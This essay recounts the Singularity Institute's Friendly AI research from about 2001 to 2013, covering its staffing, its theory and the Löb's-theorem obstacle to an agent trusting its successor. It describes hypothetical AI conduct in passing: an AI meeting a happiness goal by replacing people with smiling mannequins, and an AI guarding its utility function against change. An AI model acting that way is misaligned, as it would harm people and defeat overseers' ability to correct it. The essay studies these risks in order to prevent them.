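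They disagreed more sharply over the model of intelligence. Hibbard thought that intelligence grew out of sensory experience and learning from reward, and that Bayesian reasoning was not enough to produce it. Yudkowsky thought that learning from reward was itself a consequence of Bayesian reasoning. In his reply under the same heading, Hibbard argued that the institute's theory of safety included things that belonged in its theory of intelligence. He said causal validity needed no special provision, because any sufficiently intelligent mind would model the events that led to its creation and make value judgements about them. His argument removes only part of the work, because an intelligent traffic AI would discover that its instruction began as a typing slip, but its values would determine whether it then ignored the instruction.

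Hibbard preferred to start the AI with simple values and let learning elaborate them, as a baby's response to warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He proposed human happiness as the starting value. Experts in human behaviour would train machine-learning programs to recognise it in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that the AI could satisfy this goal with a drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Even if all six billion people then alive were permanently delighted, one quintillion smiling mannequins would outscore them by more than 150 million to one. The AI would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people.

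Hibbard began his defence by citing the AI's ability to simulate the world and predict the long-term effects of its actions. That ability alone does not answer the objection, because a better predictor would also foresee more reliably that mannequins score higher. The AI would need a definition of happiness that excluded mannequins, and Hibbard had found no such definitions in the institute's guidelines.

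His other main criticism was political. He argued that corporations and governments would own the most powerful AIs and choose their values, so the public needed regulation to protect its interests. Yudkowsky thought the danger was that people would destroy the world by accident. He wrote that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it values that represented humanity, but he also wrote, "Coming up with an FAI model that works is very hard."

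Yudkowsky went further in the same message, saying that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood the subject well enough to have written them independently. This undercut the institute's published guidelines. It also changed what kind of people the project needed, because a written design helps a team divide up work only if its members can follow it without understanding everything its author does.

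Later that month Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. Hibbard replied that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, and that he did not claim to have all the answers about how to regulate. He later drafted a regulation at the institute's request. Hibbard also pictured a much larger effort than the institute's small private team. In a message of 26 May, he put real machine intelligence decades away because he saw nobody making progress on connecting words to sensory experience. He found it easy to imagine that, once machines began to frighten the public, there would be a federal project for safe AI with a budget comparable to America's defence spending, then $400 billion a year. He did not work out what such a project would need.

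### The reversal of late 2002

By his own later account, Yudkowsky had given up the plan to start building before Hibbard wrote. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled concluding in late 2002 that his 1997 AI proposals, in so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, would have killed him and everybody else.

He had once believed that if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity, the intelligence that emerged would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". That belief helps explain why the first plan paid so little attention to the AI's goals. According to Timelines, he changed his mind when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Greater intelligence would make an AI better at achieving its goals, including bad ones.

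Yudkowsky also came to see a good outcome as a very small target among all the things an AI might do. For example, if an AI's goals have forty features that must all be right, and a team has an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting all forty is about 13 per cent. If the team is guessing, with an even chance on each, the chance falls below one in a trillion. Such a team can still truthfully say that nobody has proved its design will fail. Yudkowsky had heard that reply from other developers, and compared it to asking how he could be sure they would not win the lottery.

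This doesn't fully explain why Yudkowsky decided to stop, since a developer who discovers a serious error might correct the design and carry on. He had already noticed the problem of Friendly AI by 2001 and kept going. He had also considered that he might be making a fundamental mistake, and had argued that it was worth proceeding without full knowledge. In late 2002 he concluded that this argument had depended on his ignorance. He had accepted a risk he couldn't estimate, because he didn't know the rules and so couldn't work out the consequences of breaking them.

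Being more careful than everyone else didn't solve this either, because Yudkowsky was not being marked "on a curve", as he put it. A team with a 13 per cent chance of success will probably fail, and its AI will kill people, even if it is the best of ten teams. He wrote that the only rule that could have saved him in his earlier state was to refuse to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe".

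The decision not to start coding changed the effort estimate more than any new headcount could have. Until then, the institute had assumed that it knew enough to begin and could improve its knowledge along the way. Now somebody had to complete the theory first, and nobody could say how long that would take. One objection to waiting is that if other projects carry on, a less cautious one could finish first.

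Yudkowsky thought that attitudes among AI researchers had made the decision harder. He said they gave credit to people who had code, gave some to people who claimed they could start writing it once they had funding, and immediately lost respect for anyone who admitted to not being ready. He shared this attitude, and blamed it more than fear of losing momentum for his failure to stop earlier. If he was right, other projects' public estimates probably tended to overstate their readiness for the same reason.

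Readers of the 2008 essay disputed the new order of work. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, commented that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. This objection is strong on Yudkowsky's own terms, because he required the theory to refer to computations that the AI knows how to perform, and these depend on its design. Another reader ridiculed the idea of solving the whole problem by thinking very hard and only then implementing the solution, and compared it to planning the Great American Novel for a lifetime before writing a word. A theory that is never tested in a working program can indeed stay wrong for years without anybody finding out. But the team could get feedback without building a self-improving AI, by testing parts of the theory on programs too weak to do harm.

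### What the institute wrote at the time

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* appeared six years after the events, in a series of essays meant to teach readers to change their minds, and a single moment of realisation suits that lesson. The surviving documents support the direction of the change but suggest it was less abrupt. In his November 2002 funding appeal, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky listed "developing as much specific Friendly AI theory as possible in advance" among the project's attainable first steps and said that a great deal of work remained on it. Planning to do as much theory as possible before building does not necessarily mean waiting until the theory is sound. The appeal may, however, have preceded the realisation by a few weeks.

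On 9 December 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see research organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, and that he would offer his own ideas if anyone put up at least $100 million a year to get started. He did not expect anyone to do so, and the institute kept working on AI. A reader who found the message in 2008 asked whether it came before or after the reversal and how far back Yudkowsky had gone in reconsidering his choices. The later documents suggest he did not reconsider the choice of AI. In 2004 the institute still argued that starting a serious project took fewer resources in AI than in the alternatives.

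In April 2003 Yudkowsky posted an update to SL4 saying, according to Timelines' summary, that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers with a book on the theory and practice of rationality, an idea that presumably became the Sequences. He was still recruiting programmers several months after deciding he was not ready to program. This makes sense if he expected them to help with the theory or expected the wait to be fairly short.

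Tyler Emerson, who had become executive director that March, used the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, to announce "an upcoming software development project" to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence (Emerson 2004). He described the AI's theoretical framework as "close to completion" and much more comprehensive than the one in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He said the Friendliness theory still needed a great deal of work, but reported strong progress on a formal version and now called *Creating Friendly AI* its "informal precursor".

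The institute had reversed its view of which task was harder since 2001. It had then regarded the AI as the large job and Friendliness as a small addition. Now it thought it had nearly finished the framework for the AI and was waiting for the Friendliness theory. The report of near-completion deserves some caution, because Yudkowsky had announced a theory of general intelligence once before, in May 2000, and the institute still had no working system to test one with.

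Emerson also put the decision to wait into the institute's policy. The institute would not start a project that might endanger humanity's survival until somebody had proved that "the net result will be a positive one for all of humanity". Nobody could meet this standard if it were taken literally. A mathematician can prove that a program has a certain property, given exact assumptions about the machine it runs on, but the program's effect on all of humanity also depends on facts about people and the world that no proof can establish. A practical standard would require a proof about the program and strong evidence that the proved property is the one people need. Emerson wrote, less strictly, that the team would continue until the theory was "complete enough" to begin.

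Yudkowsky nevertheless thought the institute was close enough to starting development to form a team. The team had two confirmed members, including him, and was looking for people with expertise in software engineering and cognitive science. Suitable volunteers might start at once. The theoretical work had a very small budget, and the bulletin's fundraising drive was meant to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary.

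### The programmers it wanted

Emerson directed readers to *So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer*, an SL4 wiki page from about 2002, for the entry requirements. Yudkowsky set a standard there that even the best programmers in the world might not meet. He allowed for a limited number of programmers short of genius and encouraged everyone else to donate. The page discouraged several capable people. Some thought the institute wanted only geniuses and donors, and Yudkowsky later had to explain that the standard applied only to the final programming team.

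The page also said that the team would probably work in Java, a common commercial programming language. Readers found this comically ordinary after the demand for genius. Yudkowsky later explained that he had expected to start coding within a few years and to end up with a much larger program than he now thought necessary. He had wanted a language that a big company had thoroughly tested and that could run on many processors at once. He now believed that anybody who could write an AI at all could write it in C, an older and more basic language, "because AI is not a coding problem".

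The Java remark suggests that the institute thought it was recruiting a team that would soon write a lot of code, since a language's commercial backing hardly matters to a team that may spend years on theory. In 2004 the institute was still using a page from its earlier plan to recruit for the later one.

### What coherent extrapolated volition added to the job

In the spring of 2004, Yudkowsky wrote a new account of what the AI should do. He called the proposal Collective Volition, and it later became known as coherent extrapolated volition. He joked that the information was current as of May and should not become badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have "an unexpected insight".

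Under the proposal, the AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B goes against his words but follows what he would have asked for had he known. The AI would correct for much larger gaps in everyone's knowledge and thinking, and would act only where the resulting wishes agreed.

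On the traffic planet, the AI would work out what the Dexters and Sinisters would want if they knew the accident figures and had thought calmly about them. If nearly everyone would then choose the safer side, it could act on that. If some people would still care more about their party's side than about accidents, their wishes would conflict with everyone else's, and the AI might have to leave the matter alone.

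In the 2001 design, the programmers had to build an AI that would learn its values from them and correct their mistakes along the way. Under the 2004 proposal, they instead had to write an exact procedure that would start with facts about living people and calculate what those people would want under better conditions. The programmers' own opinions would no longer have special weight in the result. This was meant to remove any reason to fight over who wrote the program.

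Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) called the new theory an improvement because it no longer relied on "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. Hibbard still thought that it discounted the politics of the period before the Singularity. The theory also introduced phrases that were just as hard to turn into a program. To calculate what Fred would want if he knew more, the AI would have to find his wishes in his brain and add knowledge without turning him into someone else. "More like the person he wishes to be" is harder still, because Fred may have incompatible wishes about who to be. By the standard Yudkowsky had set in his answer to Hibbard, a finished theory would have to reduce each of these phrases to physical facts, sensory information and computations.

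Yudkowsky divided the task into three problems. He considered it relatively straightforward, in theory, to keep a well-specified goal unchanged while the AI rewrote itself. He thought it was harder to choose something good for the AI to do, and hardest to design a framework for stating the goal that would not automatically lead to human extinction. The problem he considered most straightforward would occupy much of the institute's mathematical research in 2012 and 2013.

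The new proposal also made it less clear how many people could usefully share the work. In September 2005 Michael Wilson, who had tried to design a general AI with others, argued on a mailing list for aspiring seed AI programmers that the core would probably come from one "mad genius". He thought a team might write the supporting systems, but that people could not build parts of the central design without understanding the rest. In *Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, Justin Corwin (2005) took the argument to SL4 and disagreed, pointing out that Google had begun as two graduate students' idea but depended on a file system, a computer cluster and data-processing software that other people had designed. He also thought a single person was "too prone to conceptual mistakes" and might get stuck or run out of ideas.

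Corwin's example shows that one person rarely builds a large system alone, but, as he partly conceded, Google's parts may be easier to separate than a mind's. His point about mistakes applies more strongly to Friendliness theory, where the institute could not safely discover an error by running the program. A lone theorist has nobody to catch such errors, and a colleague who understands only one part of the theory can't catch most of them. The institute would therefore need several people who each understood the whole theory, and in 2004 it had confirmed two members of its team.

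## The search for a few exceptional mathematicians, 2006–2012

The institute had two people on its team and an unfinished theory, and it spent the next several years looking for the rest of the team. Yudkowsky had come to think that building a Friendly AI required solving a few deep problems, and that a handful of people with very rare abilities might solve them where a large and competent staff would not. In January 2010 a LessWrong user asked, in the post *Advice for AI makers*, what to tell a man who was about to write an AI. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Friendly AI was a "humongous damn multi-genius-decade sized problem".

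This view is strongest if a missing idea is holding up the work. Suppose a researcher of rare ability has a 20 per cent chance of finding the idea in a year, and a good researcher has a 1 per cent chance. Twenty good researchers together then have about an 18 per cent chance, almost the same as the one exceptional researcher. But suppose each researcher also has a 5 per cent chance per year of producing a wrong theory that convinces everyone else. The chance of at least one such theory in a year is then 5 per cent for the exceptional researcher working alone and 64 per cent for the group of twenty.

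The institute had an unusually strong reason to prefer one exceptional mathematician to twenty less able ones, because it could not safely run the AI to find mistakes about Friendliness. It also wanted to keep some of its work secret, and each new member increased the risk of a leak. The calculation leaves out that colleagues catch one another's mistakes, which is a reason to have more than one researcher but not necessarily twenty.

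### From programmers to mathematicians

In 2004 the institute was still asking for programmers. Around 2010 a LessWrong reader asked why it recruited from a forum of amateurs when it could approach people at Google, Intel or IBM. Yudkowsky answered that this was "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted a very small group made up of medallists from the international mathematics and programming olympiads (contests for school pupils), other young prodigies and some older ones with experience. He wrote that the professional skills he needed did not exist, so he looked for evidence of talent and fast learning.

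By then Yudkowsky had discarded the design for a mind that he had announced in 2002. He said in the same discussion that writing code was easy, but that the first step was knowing which code to write, and he didn't know that. Without a design for programmers to implement, the team needed people who could find one, and he increasingly expected them to be mathematicians.

In 2011 Yudkowsky told the mathematician John Baez that he himself had practically no advanced mathematical knowledge by a real mathematician's standard, and that he planned to finish a book on rationality and then spend at least a year studying mathematics. His occasional co-worker Marcello Herreshoff, who had trained for mathematics competitions, had once proved in 30 seconds a result that Yudkowsky had failed to prove in an hour. Yudkowsky thought his strength was judging results. He would sometimes look at the end of one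 of Herreshoff's derivations and say it was wrong, and he was right about half the time.

Yudkowsky guessed that 95 per cent of the difficulty would lie in identifying which theorem was true and worth proving, and the rest in proving it, so he did not expect the work to resemble the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This guess fits poorly with recruiting olympiad medallists, because an olympiad gives contestants problems already chosen and known to be solvable. His partial answer was that he might have to get better at proving theorems before he could tell which ones to prove.

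### The missing decision theory

The theory he wanted was about how an agent should make decisions when one of the things it can change is the way it makes decisions. In the standard theory, an agent lists the possible outcomes of each action, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the results:

expected utility of an action = Σ (probability of outcome, given the action) × (value of outcome)

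The agent then takes the action with the highest total. The function that assigns the values is its utility function, which in this framework is the agent's goal.

One of the actions might be to replace the agent's own program with a faster one. The outcomes then depend on what the new program decides, including whether it installs a third program, whose decisions also matter. Yudkowsky told Baez that the existing formalisms "go into infinite loops and explode" when the agent can modify the part of itself that does the modifying. Simulating the new program does not help much, because an agent that could predict all of its successor's decisions would not need a successor. The agent needs some general reason to trust the new program, such as a proof that the program will pursue the same goal. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes that kind of trust hard to justify.

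The example of Gandhi refusing the pill was therefore only an informal argument that an AI would protect its goals. Yudkowsky said that Baez's readers might reasonably want a formal argument, but that he could not supply one. In 2011 he was working on the problem of keeping a well-specified goal unchanged, which in 2004 he had considered the most straightforward of his three problems.

He expected a solution to let the institute build a self-improving AI and know that it would keep whatever utility function it started with. After studying mathematics, he intended to complete the theory, turn it into a program and start the program, "at which point, if all goes well, we Win". He had written on LessWrong in October 2009 that if he had the complete decision process, he would be coding it already.

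Yudkowsky explained why he thought such a guarantee was possible. Chip engineers sometimes prove that a circuit with hundreds of millions of parts is correct by suggesting intermediate steps, which software then proves and checks. He suspected that a well-designed AI could verify every change to its own code in this way. It could prove that it was still weighing likely consequences by the same utility function, though not that its actions in the outside world would turn out well. It could learn from a mistake about the world, provided the mistake had not destroyed everything. A mistake that changed its utility function would be permanent, because the new function would give the AI no reason to restore the old one.

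A LessWrong reader pointed out a gap in this plan. Even if the institute could keep an AI's utility function stable, it would still have to give the AI the right one, and the reader asked whether it had solved the problem of specifying coherent extrapolated volition. Someone else asked whether the decision theory was all an AI needed to reach superhuman intelligence. The first reader replied that the AI would also need an efficient way to approximate the theory in real situations, but that the original question had been about goals. Yudkowsky's guarantee does leave this gap, because it covers "whatever" utility function the AI starts with. For example, an AI with a perfect method for preserving its goals would keep an absolute goal of painting cars green.

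The institute did recognise the second job. In September 2011 it hired Luke Muehlhauser, a self-taught writer on science and philosophy, as a research fellow. He called the second job the problem of "friendliness content" and made it the main subject of his research. In an interview on the institute's website (MIRI, 2011), he listed some of the open questions, including how the brain stores what people value, how anyone could extract a consistent set of preferences from it, how an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, and whether the answers for two different people would agree.

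Combining people's preferences is difficult even when everybody states them clearly. Suppose Ann's order of preference is parks, roads, housing; Ben's is roads, housing, parks; and Cai's is housing, parks, roads. Two of them prefer parks to roads, two prefer roads to housing, and two prefer housing to parks, so whichever option is chosen, a majority prefers another. Muehlhauser told Reddit readers in August 2012 that the institute had to solve both the mathematics of safe AI and the mathematics of aggregating and extrapolating human preferences. He conceded that the idea might prove incoherent, in which case nobody could build such an AI, and said the only way to find out was to try.

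Decision theory also involved more than one problem. In late 2010 Yudkowsky had published a proposal called timeless decision theory, which Muehlhauser described as a step towards handling logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, someone who knows the definition of pi but has not calculated its billionth digit should presumably give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10 per cent. Ordinary probability theory gives the correct digit a probability of 1, because it assumes that reasoners know everything that follows from what they know. A real AI never has time to work out all of those consequences.

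Muehlhauser counted "dozens of open problems" in Friendly AI theory, and a visiting researcher reported lists of hundreds at about the same time. Many of these may have been small, or different statements of the same difficulty. Muehlhauser thought the subject so primitive that he was not sure which fields would matter. A team of a few geniuses makes sense for a few deep problems, but the institute did not know whether there were only a few.

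### The Sequences as a job advertisement

Yudkowsky told Baez that he had spent a few years failing to get other people involved, then decided to go back and explain the basics. He did this in the Sequences, which he wrote first on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and from 2009 on LessWrong. He started with errors in human reasoning rather than with AI. He thought people could not see why AI research might be the best use of their money or time until they knew about errors such as scope insensitivity, the tendency to care roughly as much about 2,000 endangered birds as about 200,000.

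He therefore hoped readers would first learn to weigh evidence and notice their own biases, and then be able to follow the arguments about AI. He believed an intelligent person who read LessWrong from start to finish would know enough to dismiss the existing AGI projects. Some of these readers would get in touch, and a few might have the talent to join the team. He thought it was impossible to write a job advertisement for the skills he needed, and said LessWrong was probably as close as anyone could get.

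The last step was the weak point. One reader argued that some high-quality technical papers would do more than a book on rationality to attract one-in-a-million talent. Yudkowsky gave writing up his mathematics a lower priority than the book. A gifted mathematician who finished the Sequences in 2009 might well have agreed that the problem was important, but would have found few precise statements of it to work on.

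The institute invited volunteers for the summer of 2009 in *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* (2009), with some possibility of staying on. Fifteen people from LessWrong moved into a big house in Santa Clara, according to *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009), published that December. Their successors' projects included decision theory and other "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI", along with editing a forecasting website. By the summer of 2010, Fellows could stay from a week to three months, with flights, room and board paid, according to *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010).

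Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011 and noted that the programme cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, out of total spending of around $500,000 (Karnofsky 2011). Jasen Murray, who ran it, said that it had almost paid for itself in donations and mostly served to bring interesting people to the institute for a few months. The Fellows were then working on models of friendliness and on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of alien life. The programme ended in March 2011, and the institute replaced it with a summer "Rationality Bootcamp".

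At a time when Yudkowsky thought the obstacle was a few problems in mathematics, he was working on two books about rationality, and the institute's largest programme was a residence for visitors. Both make sense as ways to recruit people, if enough people join. Yudkowsky told Baez that the institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began explaining the basics. Muehlhauser was one of them. The institute first noticed him when he quickly earned more than 10,000 points from other readers on LessWrong. It hired him as a researcher, but made him executive director within about two months.

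### What Wei Dai and Carl Shulman thought of the return

Muehlhauser, who posted under the name lukeprog, invited questions about the institute in *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute* (2011). Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, wrote that after several years Yudkowsky's investment in the two blogs had apparently not produced "even a single full-time FAI researcher". He granted that a few people were almost certainly doing more and better research because of the Sequences. He asked whether the institute had expected this, and whether the effort was about to snowball or had already done as much as it could.

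Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, did not dispute the count. He said that growing numbers of very talented people in mathematics and computer science were showing interest, and that some were taking doctorates in AI. But the institute had no real core team or research programme for them to join. Yudkowsky had done most of the relevant work, with some help from Herreshoff, and had been busy for years with the blogs and the book, partly to recruit. He was also reluctant to release anything he thought would help people build AGI, so newcomers could not read some of the work they might have contributed to.

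Shulman was fairly confident that, with abundant funding, the institute could gradually assemble "pretty competent researchers" from people he already knew. He meant people with credentials such as a doctorate from a top department or a contest result that one person in 100,000 could match. He was less confident that it could recruit enough world-class talent to make up a large share of all the talent working on AGI. For comparison, he said 21 past or future Nobel laureates had worked on the Manhattan Project. A much smaller share of the world's scientists worked on AI than had worked on nuclear weapons, which made it easier for a small team to matter, but he thought the institute still needed far more talent.

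Dai then asked how talented a team had to be before its attempt to build a Friendly AI would do more good than harm. He was not convinced that even a world-class team would be talented enough. A weak team will probably build nothing, but a stronger one may be able to build an AI but not make it safe, so better recruiting could at first make the outcome worse. Dai posted a chart of how he thought the chances changed with a team's ability, and Yudkowsky replied that he liked it.

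Shulman thought that other qualities mattered more than scientific talent. He wanted a team that could abandon a line of research if it could not show that the design was safe. The most likely failure would then be that the team built nothing. Dai replied that the team might have a proof of safety and still be wrong. Cryptographers had spent decades learning how to prove systems secure, and their proofs still failed, either because they contained an error or because they defined "secure" badly. For example, a proof might cover every attacker who reads the messages but not one who measures how long the computer takes to reply. A reader objected that proofs about algorithms seemed to fail less often. Dai answered that people can easily test an algorithm and define what it means for one to be correct, and that Friendliness was probably even harder to test and define than security.

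Mathematical talent reduces errors in a proof, but it does much less to ensure that the theorem describes what people need. This is a serious problem for the plan to rely on a few exceptional mathematicians, because Yudkowsky himself estimated that most of the difficulty lay in choosing the theorem.

### Muehlhauser's plan for a team

In June 2012 Muehlhauser published a recruiting plan, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, on LessWrong. He did not think it obvious that the institute should host the team that built a Friendly AI, but he argued that preparing for such a team was worthwhile anyway because it would make the institute more effective and bring very able people to the cause.

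He called these people "superhero mathematicians", and gave six of their required traits:

- They had to be very intelligent and especially good at mathematics, probably at the level of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, because they would have to create a lot of new mathematics.
- They had to be trustworthy, because most of the work would be on the design of AI rather than on Friendliness theory, and less careful people could misuse it.
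- They had to be robustly altruistic, since the fate of humanity might be in their hands.
- They had to be hard-working and determined.
- They had to be so committed to reducing the risk from AI that a hedge fund or Google could not lure them away with what they knew.
- They had to be unusually rational, partly to avoid philosophical confusion.

The reason for the second trait shows another change in the institute's view of the work. In 2004 the institute thought its AI framework was nearly complete and was waiting for the Friendliness theory. Now Muehlhauser expected most of the work to be on the AI, and a questioner in the November 2011 discussion quoted Yudkowsky as saying something similar in a recent talk.

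Muehlhauser thought the number of qualified people on Earth might be "very close to 0". Rough arithmetic makes this plausible. If one person in 100,000 has the mathematical ability, about 70,000 people had it in 2012. If each of the other five traits independently occurs in one in ten of them, the expected number of people with all six is 0.7.

He therefore proposed to train the people he could not find. He thought mathematical ability was the hardest trait to change, so the institute would start with people who had it and teach them rationality and the risks of AI. It would focus on the few who became deeply committed, and choose the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined of them. Those people would work with the institute for three months, and it would then pick the best few for the team.

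Suppose the training raised the share of people who were committed from one in ten to one in two, and did the same for the share who were rational. If the institute trained all 70,000 people, the number who were suitable would rise from 0.7 to about 17. If it trained only 1,000, the expected number would be 0.25. The real traits are probably correlated, which would make these numbers much higher, and the figures of one in ten are invented. Still, the plan needed either a very large intake or an unusually good way of telling in advance who would be suitable.

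Muehlhauser's companion post, *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), described ways to find candidates. Mathematically able people who already cared about the risk would hold planned conversations with promising students and refer the interested ones to someone else. The institute would also start to fill a gap in the Sequences by writing up its open problems, so that even students who thought the risk unimportant might find something they wanted to work on.

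### The doubts about mathematicians

Commenters on the June plan asked why the institute was so attached to the olympiad. Contest problems are artificial, and some of the best solvers have trained on them for years. A gold medallist reported having hardly used mathematics since university. Another reader proposed original research as a better predictor, but someone replied that young people have rarely done any, and that an adviser has often planned the research they have done. Paul Christiano, a silver medallist and research associate at the institute, defended contests as an early sign of general intelligence that gives fewer false positives than most. He also said that most people at that level of ability had no medal and that some medallists were below it.

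A commenter pointed out that high-school pupils and new undergraduates would need at least five to ten years to learn enough to do basic research. Someone replied that the institute could use those years to interest the students in rationality and the risks of AI. That reply is sensible if there is time to spare, but Muehlhauser's plan did not include those years in any schedule.

A young mathematician questioned whether only geniuses could contribute. In this commenter's experience, a new theory needs a few people with creative ideas and many who can understand and develop those ideas, until the next creative person can see what is missing. If so, it would be cheaper, and perhaps better, to accept more ordinary mathematicians who had the other traits. The proposal suits a theory with some agreed foundations, which Friendliness theory lacked. It also conflicts with secrecy, though another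 reader suggested that the institute could compromise by giving outsiders grants to solve limited, harmless problems.

One critic made the sharpest objection, that mathematicians do not invent things. The critic argued that the Wright brothers needed little mathematics to fly and that their most powerful tool was a wind tunnel. The institute should therefore recruit the inventors who would otherwise build AGI first. Others offered Alan Turing and John von Neumann as counterexamples, and the critic replied that engineers had built the early computers. The more useful reply was that inventors usually draw on existing mathematics, whereas the mathematics needed for Friendly AI was apparently missing. The wind tunnel also let the Wrights test a wing before they trusted their lives to it, but the institute thought nobody could safely test a finished AI that way.

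One commenter thought the institute planned to surround a single philosophical thinker like Yudkowsky with mathematicians, and asked who would catch that thinker's mistakes. The commenter wrote that if the institute could find only one such person, it should not build the team at all. Corwin had raised the same worry about a lone genius in 2005, and adding mathematicians does not resolve it when the most likely mistakes are in the philosophy.

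### How many people, and for how long?

The institute's leaders published very few numbers in these years for the size of the team or the length of the work, and most of them measured something else:

| Date | Source | Figure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | Yudkowsky, on *Advice for AI makers* | "multi-genius-decade" | He did not say how many geniuses or decades |
| February 2011 | Institute staff, to Karnofsky | Several million dollars a year | Only once the institute had the groundwork and the right team |
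| 2011 | Yudkowsky, to Baez | At least a year | For studying mathematics, before the main work on decision theory |
| June 2012 | Muehlhauser, in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* | Three months | For the trial of each candidate, with no size for the team |
| August 2012 | Muehlhauser, on Reddit | Fewer than five people | Full-time technical researchers already working on Friendly AI |

The first figure is the closest to an estimate of effort. If "multi" means between three and nine, the job would take 30 to 90 person-years, so nine geniuses might need between three and ten years. Someone defending the institute on LessWrong did speak of "nine people in a basement", but to describe a small project rather than to propose a staffing plan. Measuring the work in person-years also assumes that geniuses can divide it, which is doubtful if each has to understand the whole theory.

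The budget gives a second way to guess the number of researchers. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year in 2011. If each researcher cost twice that with an office and support, $3 million a year would pay for about 19. This is close to the couple of dozen staff Yudkowsky had foreseen in 2000, but this spending would begin only after the groundwork was done, and the Institute's staff gave Karnofsky no cost or date for that.

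Muehlhauser told Reddit's readers that the single most likely time for the first superhuman AI to be built, by anyone, was about 2060. He did not say when the institute would know how to make such an AI Friendly.

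## Open-ended research on the foundations, 2012–2013

In June 2012 Muehlhauser was planning how to find and train a team of superhero mathematicians. By April 2013 the institute had put a different task first, because many of its problems were not yet ready for such a team. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI 2013), published that month, divided the open problems of Friendly AI into "philosophy problems" and "math problems". A mathematician can start on a math problem immediately, because somebody has stated what would count as a solution. MIRI wrote of the philosophy problems that "we don't even know how to state them crisply", and gave as its example the extrapolation of human values, on which the whole 2004 proposal depends.

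The institute hoped to turn every philosophy problem into a math problem in time. Until that happens, the effort needed to solve these problems can't be estimated. For example, nobody can say how many people it will take to work out what someone would want if they knew more, because nobody can yet say what form the answer should have.

For 2013 the institute chose to work on problems that were already mathematical. It said that valuable philosophical research was hard to buy and that mathematics attracted academics faster. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters that the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on the institute's first mathematical draft within hours. These are sensible reasons for starting with mathematics, but they don't show that the mathematical problems mattered most.

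MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, published in November 2013, presented the study of cause and effect as the model for the new approach. Philosophers argued for centuries about how to learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that data can sometimes reveal causes without an experiment. Suppose rain and a neighbour's sprinkler occur independently, but on days when the lawn is wet, the sprinkler is less likely to have been on if it rained. If the wet lawn caused both, rain and the sprinkler would normally be linked across all days. Given some assumptions, the pattern therefore suggests that rain and the sprinkler make the lawn wet. Engineers then wrote software that finds such patterns in seconds.

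Friendly AI was mostly still at the first stage. According to MIRI, researchers had turned only toy versions of two pieces of the self-modification problem into mathematics. They had done so to study them, not because they thought the toy versions captured everything. MIRI thought people were fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out".

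Its example of something left out was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the observations and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Some sophisticated thinkers had called it a complete solution to learning from experience. But the ideal reasoner is outside the world it predicts, so it cannot properly represent the possibility that an anvil will fall on its own hardware. Such a gap is bad for estimates of effort as well as for safety, because a problem that everyone has counted as solved may still need work.

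### An agent that wants to trust its successor

The institute's best example of a math problem was the one Yudkowsky had described to Baez, in which an agent decides whether to replace itself. Suppose a traffic AI changes a signal only after proving that the change is safe. It writes its proofs in a formal system, T, whose axioms and rules of inference cover arithmetic and the behaviour of the roads. The AI must now decide whether to hand over to a faster successor that uses T and follows the same rule.

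The first AI can't check each of the successor's changes in advance, but it does know that the successor will make a change only if T proves the change safe. To approve the successor, it therefore needs to prove a general principle:

If T proves that a change is safe, then the change is safe.

To anyone who trusts T, this looks too obvious to need a proof. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system like T can almost never prove it. Write □φ for "T proves φ", where φ is any sentence. Löb's theorem is:

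If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it can already prove φ. If the traffic AI could prove the general principle for every possible change, then by Löb's theorem it could prove that every possible change was safe, including turning all the lights green at once. In the extreme case, if T can prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it can also prove 0 = 1, which makes it worthless.

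The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves S, then φ". Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences in arithmetic. Assume that T proves (□φ → φ), and reason inside T:

1. Suppose T proves S. T can check proofs, so it also proves that it proves S.
2. S amounts to "if T proves S, then φ", so T can put the two together and prove φ.
3. By the assumption, if T proves φ, then φ is true.
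4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if T proves S, then φ. That is what S amounts to, so T has now proved S.
5. T can check that it has proved S, and by step 4 it concludes φ.

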